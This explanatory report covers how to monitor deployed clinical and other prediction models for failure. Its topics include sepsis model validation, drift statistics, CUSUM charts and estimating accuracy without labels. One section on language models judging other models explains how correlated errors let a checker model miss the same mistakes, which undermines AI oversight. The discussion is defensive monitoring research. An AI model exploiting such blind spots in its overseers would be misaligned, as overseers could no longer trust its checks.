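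The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of the same version, in which the model's area under the curve dropped from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the test included only scores from before treatment began.

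Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site, but false alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the first.

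The alerts could have affected these results, because a patient in that study counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, and the case would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely.

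Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the second version without showing doctors its scores. Across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern US, the area under the curve was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis the model was trained on, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other standard definitions. Two hospitals could therefore get noticeably different results from the same model by defining sepsis differently. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the definition before looking at the results.

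A good result elsewhere doesn't guarantee a good result locally either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. The original sepsis model averaged 0.65, but in one study of nine hospitals its results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Some of Epic's other models came closer to the company's figures. A model that predicts patient deterioration averaged 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests, while an end-of-life index averaged 0.76 against 0.89.

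### Figures that someone may want to distort

Nothing suggests that anyone distorted the results in these cases on purpose. Governments, however, have a reason to overstate economic growth. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared official growth figures for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with night-time light recorded by satellites.

Places generally get brighter at night as their economies grow, and governments would find it very hard to fake this. Martinez explains in an interview with the University of Chicago that he used the relationship between light and growth in democracies with reliable figures as his baseline. If a 10% increase in light goes with 3% growth in those democracies, but autocracies typically report 4% growth for the same increase, the autocracies are probably exaggerating.

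Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. Autocracies and democracies could also differ in how much light their economies produce as they grow, but according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap. The gap was also larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints, which supports the idea that the exaggeration was deliberate. Because the 35% is an average, it cannot be used to show that a particular country's figure is false.

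The triage tool's flags can similarly be compared with the ambulance service's records, which someone tampering with the flags inside the hospital may be unable to access. The comparison offers no protection if the attacker can alter both, for example by coordinating false readings across several sensors.

### Using a second model as the check

The ambulance ratings cover only some patients, but a second model could score all of them. Staff would then review the cases in which the two models disagree. This reveals an error by the first model only if the second model gets the case right.

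Suppose each model gives a yes-or-no answer and is wrong in a fraction p of cases. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models are always wrong on the same cases. Then

share of cases in which both are wrong = p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

If two models are each wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases, so comparing their outputs exposes 90% of the first model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, and the comparison exposes only 45% of the first model's errors.

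| Correlation between errors | Both models wrong | Models disagree | First model's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 4.5% | 22.5% |

High agreement can therefore be misleading. Two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 agree on 91% of cases, while two equally accurate models with independent errors agree on only 82%. To distinguish these situations, reviewers have to check a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. In 200 such cases, they should find about 12 errors if the correlation is 0.5, but only two or three if the errors are independent.

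In the district, the faulty tool misses three urgent patients a day. Suppose a second model flags 80% of urgent patients and 10% of the others, regardless of which patients the tool flags. Each day it would flag six or seven district patients whom the tool did not. Doctors who reviewed these would find 2.4 of the three missed patients on average. To be sure of finding all three, they would have to review all 43 or 44 patients the tool did not flag. But if the second model learned from the same intensive-care admissions as the tool, it might miss the same three people.

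### Shared errors among language models

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, so correlated errors are a practical concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. If a question has three wrong answers and both models pick one at random, they will match a third of the time.

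The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also have more strongly correlated errors. An operator who chooses the two most accurate models may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes. Two versions of one model are likely to be a poor choice here for the same reason, although disagreements between them can signal drift.

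Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are closer to being right, so better models choose them more often. The paper acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike. The reason for the agreement matters less to someone using one model to check another, because the checker will miss the error either way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that also takes into account agreement on correct answers and the probabilities the models give each answer.

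A second model can still help find errors when its errors correlate with those of the first. In the table above, the first model is wrong in half of all disagreements, whatever the correlation, whereas a reviewer checking cases at random would find one of its errors in every ten. A higher correlation does leave more errors undetected.

A less accurate second model can expose more errors if it is built differently from the first. Suppose the second model is wrong 20% of the time, but the correlation between its errors and the first model's is only 0.1. The two models are then wrong together in 3.2% of cases, and disagreement exposes 68% of the first model's errors instead of 45%. Reviewers have more work, however, because the models disagree on about 24% of cases instead of 9%.

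The value of comparing a system with a second model can depend heavily on what the second model is trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models in the same way to predict different outcomes, such as total cost and the number of active chronic conditions. The models performed similarly by ordinary measures of accuracy, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group chosen by the cost model and 26.7% of the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model. A second cost model would probably have picked out much the same patients for extra care as the commercial score did, whereas a comparison with the chronic-conditions model would have exposed the problem.

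## Monitoring inputs and outputs for drift

Hand-checked samples, ambulance ratings and second models all require information from outside the tool. Drift monitoring uses the inputs and outputs the tool already records. Software can compare these records with the reference period every day, for every patient, at little cost. But the records do not include the true outcome, so the comparison can detect a change but cannot show whether the tool is wrong.

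### Inputs, outputs and the relation between them

Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies, distinguish three kinds of drift. With X for the inputs, Ŷ for the system's output and Y for the true outcome, they are:

- feature drift, a change in P(X), such as older patients arriving from the district
- prediction drift, a change in P(Ŷ), such as a drop in the share of patients flagged
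- concept drift, a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each true outcome for patients with given inputs.

Concept drift can leave every chart of inputs and outputs flat. Suppose 200 patients a day arrive with a mild fever and normal blood pressure, and the tool flags none of them. In the reference period, 2% of them, or 4 a day, needed urgent review. A new strain of infection raises this to 6%, or 12 a day, although the patients look the same on arrival. Across all patients, the tool now misses 28 urgent cases a day instead of 20, and its sensitivity falls from 80% to 74%. The tool computes its flags from the inputs alone, so neither has changed, and the problem could be detected only from true outcomes.

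Human decisions can also cause drift. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of new clinical guidelines that change the correct answer for patients with the same features. Sometimes the change lasts only a few days. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, followed a model that predicts missed appointments at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. During storms, floods and heat waves, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's area under the curve fell by up to 0.084 from an already modest 0.646. A storm doesn't change a patient's age or history of missed appointments, so charts of such inputs would give no warning.

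Many input changes do no harm. The model may barely use the variable that changed, or it may be just as accurate for the new patients as for earlier ones. If a housing estate for young families opens in the district, the average age of patients will fall and the tool will correctly flag a smaller share of them.

An alarm on a single variable therefore has several possible explanations. Leest and colleagues describe a shop that uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and whose data suddenly shows fewer visits from younger users. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the data format and corrupted the input. The engineer has to check marketing calendars, error logs and market news to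 find out which happened.

Credit scoring has a similar problem. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical new lender that checks everyone's credit record for marketing purposes. Each check adds an enquiry to the record, so a scoring model that treats enquiries as a sign of risk rates people as riskier, although their finances are the same. A drift statistic cannot distinguish this change from the arrival of riskier customers.

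### Choosing what to compare

To set up a drift chart, the hospital chooses a reference period, the variables to follow, a window (the number of days or patients in each comparison) and an alarm threshold.

The reference period should be long enough to include ordinary variation, ideally a full year if illness is seasonal. Checking a sample from that period by hand can show whether the tool was sound at the time. A short reference period makes alarms hard to interpret. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues tracked how much the accuracy of an intensive-care model differed between men and women. They used 18-day windows, and only the first two served as the reference. The chart later rose to 0.231, above its warning threshold of 0.225, and then fell back. The researchers think small numbers of patients in some windows probably caused the alarm.

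The variables should include the tool's outputs and its most important inputs, by district as well as overall. Charting how often each input is missing and how old it is also helps. The Bern model predicts circulatory failure partly from lactate, a blood measurement. Among patients who developed circulatory failure within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when the last lactate test was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. Staff could mistake the falling score for an improvement. An earlier evaluation on past records had found only a minor effect, but it excluded the moments when lactate measurements were missing. If a ward started ordering the test less often, a chart of the measurements' age would show the change, even though a chart of their values might not.

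A longer window reduces noise but delays detection. The threshold depends on the window and on the statistic.

### Two drift statistics

The population stability index (PSI) is common in banking. It divides a variable into groups and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (p_i − q_i) × ln(p_i / q_i),

where q_i is the share in group i during the reference period and p_i is the share now. Suppose a large care home opens in the district and the ages of the district's patients change as follows.

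| Age | Reference period (q) | Now (p) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 15% | 0.104 |
| 40 to 69 | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| 70 or over | 30% | 55% | 0.152 |

The district's sum is about 0.28. As a rule of thumb, *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, classes a change below 0.1 as very slight, from 0.1 to 0.2 as minor, and above 0.2 as significant. But if ages elsewhere in the hospital started out the same and have not changed, the index for all patients is only 0.0008.

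The index can also miss changes within a group. If the average age of the over-70s rose from 75 to 85, the shares in the table would stay the same. Du Pisanie and colleagues therefore advise testing the ungrouped data as well.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this. For every value x, it compares the share of cases at or below x in the two periods, and it reports the largest gap:

D = max over x of |F_now(x) − F_reference(x)|.

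The share of the district's patients who are under 70 fell from 70% to 45%, so D, the largest gap between the two cumulative age distributions, is at least 0.25. With n cases in one period and m in the other, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a 5% false alarm rate signals a change when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). For two months of 1,500 patients each, that threshold is about 0.05, so the test easily detects the change.

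For the whole hospital, the gap shrinks to 0.0125. With 30,000 patients in each month, the critical value is 0.011, so the test might signal a change that is negligible by the PSI. With even more data, it will signal differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change, which avoids this problem.

The PSI's fixed thresholds cause the opposite problem in small samples. Even if nothing has changed, random variation gives an average PSI of roughly (number of groups − 1)/n when the reference period is much larger than the current sample. With ten groups and 50 patients, that is 0.18, just below the threshold for a significant change. Staff can set a better threshold by drawing many random samples, each the same size as the current one, from the reference distribution, calculating the index for each, and using the value that only 5% of them exceed.

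### Charting the district on its own

The fault in the hospital example removes two flags a day, both from the district. To detect a drop in the daily average with a one-sided 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the hospital needs

days = ((1.645 + 0.842) × standard deviation / drop)².

The 1.645 sets the false alarm rate and the 0.842 sets the power. Suppose each patient independently has a 17% chance of being flagged, which allows the number of urgent patients to vary from day to day. The standard deviation is then √(1,000 × 0.17 × 0.83), or 11.9 flags, for the whole hospital and √(50 × 0.17 × 0.83), or 2.66 flags, for the district.

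| | Normal daily flags | Drop | Standard deviation | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital | 170 | 2 | 11.9 | about 220 |
| District | 8.5 | 2 | 2.66 | about 11 |

The drop is the same in both rows, but the other 950 patients add noise to the hospital's total. The tool would miss about 440 extra urgent patients over 220 days, compared with 22 over 11 days.

A total can also stay flat because changes cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that if one variable moves credit applicants towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, the average predicted risk may not change.

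The 11-day figure is based on a single test at the end of a fixed period. Nobody knows when a fault will begin, so the hospital needs a rule it can apply every day.

### Adding up small shortfalls

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. The rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t is above h.

Here x_t is the value on day t and μ is its average in the reference period. The allowance k, usually half the change the hospital wants to detect, makes S drift back towards zero when nothing is wrong. The maximum keeps S from falling below zero, so a long period of good results cannot hide a later fault.

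The rule detects increases, so the hospital looks for a drop in flags by charting the daily number of district patients the tool does not flag. This number averages 41.5 normally and 43.5 with the fault. With k = 1, each day adds x_t − 42.5 to the sum. Suppose the fault starts on day 1, S starts at zero and h is 12.

| Day | Flagged | Not flagged (x) | x − 42.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 41 | −1.5 | 0 |
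| 2 | 6 | 44 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | 45 | +2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 43 | +0.5 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 46 | +3.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 8 | 42 | −0.5 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 6 | 44 | +1.5 | 8.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 45 | +2.5 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 7 | 43 | +0.5 | 11.5 |
| 11 | 5 | 45 | +2.5 | 14.0 (alarm) |

No single day is unusual, not even day 6 with its four flags, because a sound tool flags four or fewer district patients on about one day in 17. Under a standard approximation that treats the daily counts as normally distributed, this chart takes about 12 days on average to detect the fault and gives a false alarm about every eight months. Raising h to 15 increases the average detection time to about 15 days and the time between false alarms to about a year and a half.

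*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, compares the CUSUM with a Shewhart chart, which gives an alarm when a single point is more than three standard deviations from the average. With k set to 0.5 standard deviations and h to 5, the CUSUM gives a false alarm every 465 points on average, and the Shewhart chart every 370.

| Size of the change, in standard deviations | Average points to detection, CUSUM | Average points to detection, Shewhart |
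|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The Shewhart chart is faster than the CUSUM only for large changes, so factories often run both. The chapter also describes restarting a CUSUM after a repair with S at half of h instead of zero. The chart then detects a remaining shift of one standard deviation in 6.4 points on average instead of 10.4, while the gap between false alarms shortens only from 465 points to 430.

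### False alarms from repeated testing

A hospital may have dozens of variables to chart. If it tests 50 of them every day at a 5% false alarm rate, it will get an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, or more than 900 a year, even when the tool is sound. If the tests are independent, there will be at least one false alarm on 92% of days. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue among the main difficulties practitioners report.

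The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests then has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and a sound tool sets off an alarm on about one day in 20. The stricter threshold slows detection, so the single test on the district needs about 27 days of data instead of 11 to keep the same power. For large numbers of simultaneous tests, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends newer methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false.

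The choice of statistic also affects how often false alarms occur. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 variables. Each day's batch came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The PSI used ten groups and a threshold of 0.2. Another method used a classifier to distinguish current records from reference records and raised an alarm if it succeeded too often. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30.

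| Records per day | PSI | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The district has only 50 patients a day, so a daily PSI chart with these settings could trigger an alarm every day. Combining six days of patients would give batches of 300.

A method that rarely gives false alarms can still miss drift. When Singh shifted the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the change on up to 90% of days and the classifier on up to 46%. A third method, maximum mean discrepancy, almost never gave a false alarm but also detected almost none of the shifts at its default settings.

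The simulation is less useful as evidence about the Bonferroni correction. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. Even a single test at the 5% level should raise false alarms on an average of 1.5 days out of 30. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov counts are lower than that, so the test was probably stricter than its stated threshold.

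### Why a threshold may not transfer

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a CUSUM chart on a fault much like the one in the hospital example. They simulated 16 diseases in each of three patient cohorts, for 48 runs in total. The chart tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with no insurance or Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. Calculating this gap requires true outcomes, which the simulation supplied.

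Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients, and the first eight served as the reference period. From window 20, the researchers progressively suppressed correct positive predictions for the disadvantaged group. They set the alarm threshold at four, six or eight times the standard deviation in the reference period, subject to a minimum.

| Threshold | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay in windows | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
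|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1.46 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 2.50 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 2.87 | 11 | 52 |

The strictest threshold cut false alarms by four-fifths and lost only three detections. The average delay grew from about 1,800 patients to 3,400, which understates how much detection slowed because the average excludes shifts the chart never detected.

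But the errors depended mostly on the cohort. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. That second cohort had the noisiest reference period, so the rule gave it the highest threshold, even though the shift was already hardest to detect there. Those seven shifts went undetected at every threshold. Because the data are synthetic, the detection rates are weak evidence about real hospitals. The errors will probably depend on the reference period there too, since this happens with any rule that sets its threshold from past noise. Roy and colleagues recommend deciding on an acceptable false alarm rate in advance and calibrating the threshold on sound data from the population where the system will run.

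They also recommend publishing the smallest effect a check could detect next to its result, since a chart may look flat only because the group is too small. With 80% power, the smallest drop the district chart can detect in a single day is about 6.6 flags, most of the normal 8.5. Over 44 days, it can detect a drop of one flag a day.

### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

Noori and colleagues describe a case in which input monitoring worked. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients will be hospitalized within a year. Nurses contact patients every six months to two years, depending on the predicted risk. One input is the patient's most recent result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme measured in blood.

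In mid-2023 the monitoring system detected a shift in the LDH values. Clalit investigated and found that its laboratories had switched to a new testing kit in March. The LDH distribution kept moving away from the old one over the next 18 months, probably because the model uses each patient's latest result and the old values disappeared only as patients had new tests.

To measure the effect, Clalit ran the model on past data at three-month intervals, with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months, the uncorrected values would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one point for about 1%. The harm was therefore small, although it would have been larger if the model had relied more on LDH. Staff could not learn this from the alarm alone and had to trace the cause and rerun the model. To learn whether the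 drift had made predictions less accurate, they would also have needed true outcomes or a way to estimate accuracy without them.

### Drift in text and in the work of agents

Because a language model's written advice has no single score to chart, staff can record features of each answer, such as the recommended action, the length and whether it mentions a fever, and use the same charts by district. They could also train a classifier to tell recent answers from old ones, as in Singh's simulation, but it might succeed because of a harmless change in style. These checks could also miss a harmful change, such as summaries that start leaving out allergies but keep the same length and tone.

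Hospitals can also chart how often a model's repeated answers to the same question agree. At UC San Diego Health, a language model reads patient records to fill in a report on the quality of sepsis care, and it answers each question several times. Noori and colleagues found that pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. The rate was nearly 99% for whether a patient had refused treatment, but 86.4% for identifying an infection, which requires interpreting notes. They saw no sign of drift over three months. A fall in agreement would be a reason to investigate, but high agreement does not show that the answers are right.

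Language models can also act as agents, which take several steps and use other software. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, argues that standard drift tools suit these agents poorly because the tools are designed for structured inputs and a single number as output. The evidence is accounts of failures in running systems, so it shows which failures can happen but not how often they do.

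In one case, a service that supplied user profiles began to time out. The system filled the gaps with old or default values in the correct format, and wrongly approved more requests from one group of users. The logs recorded no failures. Staff found the problem only when they compared the times of the slow responses with the changes in decisions. A chart of how often the system substituted old or default values would have shown the problem more directly.

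In another case, a recommendation system gradually narrowed its output to repetitive content while its usual accuracy measures stayed normal. A check of how varied the recommendations were detected the problem in one to two weeks. One measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p_i × log2(p_i), where p_i is the share of outputs of type i. If a system gives eight kinds of advice equally often, the entropy is 3 bits. If one kind rises to 65% and the others fall to 5% each, it drops to 1.9 bits. The cause could be a change in the users, the data or the model itself, and rerunning a fixed set of questions can help show whether the model has changed.

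### Slow change and moving reference periods

To allow for seasons and ordinary change, a hospital might compare each month with the one before, but this makes slow faults very hard to detect. Suppose the district's daily flags fall by 0.1 a month, from 8.5 to 6.5 over 20 months. Each month then has about 3 fewer flags than the last, while the difference between two months has a standard deviation of about 21 from chance alone. The last month has 60 fewer flags than the original month, a difference of nearly three standard deviations.

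A CUSUM chart has the same weakness if staff keep recalculating μ. The chart would probably give an alarm within the first year if μ stayed fixed, but if staff recalculated μ every month, S would grow only slightly faster than it does when the tool is sound. Comparing each quarter with the previous one at Clalit would also have hidden much of the change in LDH values.

Real models can decline slowly. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which four models that predicted hospital deaths in Maryland remained effective for more than a year after training, then gradually got worse. In another study, models of acute kidney injury stayed about equally good at ranking patients by risk for nine years, but their probability estimates became less accurate.

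With a fixed reference period, legitimate changes accumulate until the chart is always in alarm. The hospital can compare current data with both the same month of the previous year, to allow for seasons, and a fixed period. Staff should replace the fixed period only after a new hand-checked sample, including enough urgent patients from each district, shows that the tool is still sound. If they replace it just because the alarms are a nuisance, they may make a fault part of the new baseline.

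## Estimating accuracy before the true outcomes are known

Drift charts can show that the patients or the flags have changed, but the hospital also wants to know whether the tool has become less accurate. The true outcomes may take a long time to arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Several methods therefore try to estimate current accuracy from the tool's current inputs and outputs, using older cases with known outcomes as a guide.

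### Why every estimate rests on an assumption

Suppose ten patients arrive from the district today. The hospital can see each patient's fever, score and flag. The last two columns show who needs urgent review if the illnesses are the usual ones, and who needs it if a new strain makes patients with a mild fever much sicker than before.

| Patient | Fever | Score | Flagged | Urgent (usual illnesses) | Urgent (new strain) |
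|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 0.8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | High | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | High | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | High | 0.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Mild | 0.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Mild | 0.2 | No | No | Yes |
| 7 | Mild | 0.1 | No | No | Yes |
| 8 | None | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| 9 | None | 0.1 | No | No | No |
| 10 | None | 0.1 | No | No | No |

With the usual illnesses, the tool is right about eight patients and flags three of the four urgent ones. With the new strain, it is right about six patients and flags three of the six urgent ones. The hospital sees the same information in both situations, so any accuracy estimate calculated from that information will be the same in both and must be wrong in at least one.

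Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the old cases and the current inputs is not enough to work out an arbitrary model's accuracy. Doing so also requires assumptions that determine how likely each outcome now is for given inputs.

Using several measures at once doesn't avoid the problem. In records of 1.37 million loans, Solozobov changed the relation between applications and outcomes but left the applications unchanged. Four measures, covering the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence, did not change at all, and could not have, because none of them uses the outcomes.

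Most methods assume either covariate shift or label shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but patients with the same inputs are as likely to be urgent as before. Under label shift, urgent cases become more or less common, but the mix of inputs within the urgent and non-urgent groups stays the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) gives an example of label shift in which a pandemic changes how common a viral pneumonia is among people whose lung X-rays a model classifies.

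The choice between assuming covariate shift and label shift can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the triage tool starts flagging 240 of 1,000 patients a day instead of 170. In the reference period, 47% of flagged patients and 2.4% of the others were urgent. Under covariate shift, with the flag as the only input, those two rates still hold, so about 131 patients are urgent and the tool misses 18 of them. Under label shift, the tool still flags 80% of urgent patients and 10% of the others, so 200 patients are urgent and it misses 40. The number of flags is equally consistent with both assumptions, so someone has to find out why it rose.

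### Using the model's own confidence

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so that 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 are urgent. If scores are calibrated, the probability that the tool is right is the score for a flagged patient and one minus the score for any other patient. The simplest estimate of accuracy, called average confidence, is the mean of these probabilities over the current cases.

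In the reference period, the hospital's scores average 0.47 for the 170 flagged patients and 0.024 for the other 830. The tool's average confidence is therefore (170 × 0.47 + 830 × (1 − 0.024))/1,000, or 89%, which matches its actual accuracy. The estimate remains correct only if the scores stay calibrated. Modern neural networks are typically overconfident, and Moreo notes that the usual corrections, fitted on old cases, often fail after a shift.

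Garg and colleagues replace the average with a count, in a method called average thresholded confidence:

1. Calculate the error rate on old checked cases, here 11%.
2. Find the confidence value t that 11% of those old cases fall below.
3. Estimate the current error rate as the share of current cases that fall below the same t.

If t is 0.5 and 15% of current cases score below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The scores no longer have to be true probabilities, but the number of cases below t must keep matching the number of errors.

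Accuracy is a poor target for the hospital, because a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for 90% of patients, while the real tool is correct for 89%. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. They therefore calibrate each class separately, which also lets them estimate sensitivity. Their tests covered 6,572 settings, and the method reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks.

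With calibrated scores, the hospital can estimate sensitivity as

sum of the scores of flagged patients / sum of the scores of all patients.

In the reference period this gives 80/100, or 80%, which is correct. In the failing district, however, the tool flags an average of 6.5 of 50 patients a day instead of 8.5. If the average scores of flagged and unflagged patients are the same as before, the scores add up to 3.06 for the flagged patients and 1.05 for the others. The estimated sensitivity is then 74%, but the true figure is 40%. The estimate is too high because the two extra patients the tool misses have low scores, so the formula treats them as almost certainly well.

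### Reweighting old cases

A second method uses old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble current patients. Each case's weight is the share of similar patients now divided by their share in the old sample. The hospital could use this method if the ages in the district changed as they did when the care home opened, and it knew how often the tool was wrong in each age group.

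| Age | Share of old sample | Share now | Weight | Tool wrong in old sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 30% | 15% | 0.50 | 6% |
| 40 to 69 | 40% | 30% | 0.75 | 8% |
| 70 or over | 30% | 55% | 1.83 | 20% |

The old error rate was 11%. With the new shares it becomes 0.15 × 6% + 0.30 × 8% + 0.55 × 20%, or 14.3%. With dozens of inputs, there are too many combinations to count this way. The hospital can instead train a classifier to distinguish current records from old ones and calculate the weights from its probabilities.

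Reweighting assumes covariate shift. If the over-70s in the old sample lived at home but the new ones are care-home residents who have serious infections without fever, 20% is probably too low for the new patients. The old sample must also include patients like the current ones, because no weight can make up for a missing group. Uneven weights also make the estimate less precise. Here, 1,000 old cases give an estimate about as precise as 760 equally weighted ones would.

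### Disagreement among models that fit the old data

Many models can fit the same old cases about equally well. If they disagree on a current case, the old data were not enough to determine the right answer, and at least one of the models must be wrong. A simple way to estimate the error rate is to train two models on the same data with different random starting points and use the share of current cases on which they disagree.

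Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, use this idea to build D3M, which raises an alarm rather than estimating accuracy as a number. The developer first trains a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each patient instead of a single set. The average of this range gives the main prediction, and random draws from it give many alternative sets of predictions.

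The calibration stage measures how much disagreement is normal. The software draws a batch of m old cases that it did not use in training, such as 200 patients, and generates 5,000 alternative sets of predictions for them. For each set, it calculates the share of patients on which the alternative differs from the main prediction, and it keeps the highest share:

φ = max over k of (number of cases on which alternative k differs from the main prediction) / m.

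It repeats this for 1,000 batches, which gives a distribution of φ for sound operation. This stage needs no true outcomes.

In the alarm stage, the software calculates φ in the same way for m current patients. For a 5% false alarm rate, it raises an alarm if φ is at or above the 95th percentile of the old values. Suppose φ was below 14% in 950 of the 1,000 old batches. A current batch with a φ of 19% would set off the alarm, and one with 12% would not. At 50 patients a day, the district would fill a batch of 200 in four days.

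Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on each half-year from 2018 through 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely gave an alarm, but measures of how far the data had moved from the earlier distribution often flagged these harmless changes.

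To simulate a harmful change, the researchers trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures that included patients over 85. Deaths were almost ten times as common in the older group (7.8% against 0.8%). As the share of older patients grew, the model performed worse and D3M raised alarms more often. It did so about as reliably as the strongest competing methods. This change was more abrupt than most hospitals will see, so the test provides little evidence of how well D3M detects slow or local faults.

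The batch size also matters. On three other datasets where the model's performance was known to have dropped, D3M detected the following share of drops, with a false alarm rate below 10%.

| Cases per batch | Heart disease at other hospitals | Newly collected photographs | Tissue images from another hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
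| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Results for small batches varied widely between training runs. With 50 heart patients, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points. The researchers kept only runs in which the false alarm rate stayed below 10% on old data, so a hospital would have to check the false alarm rate before using the alarm.

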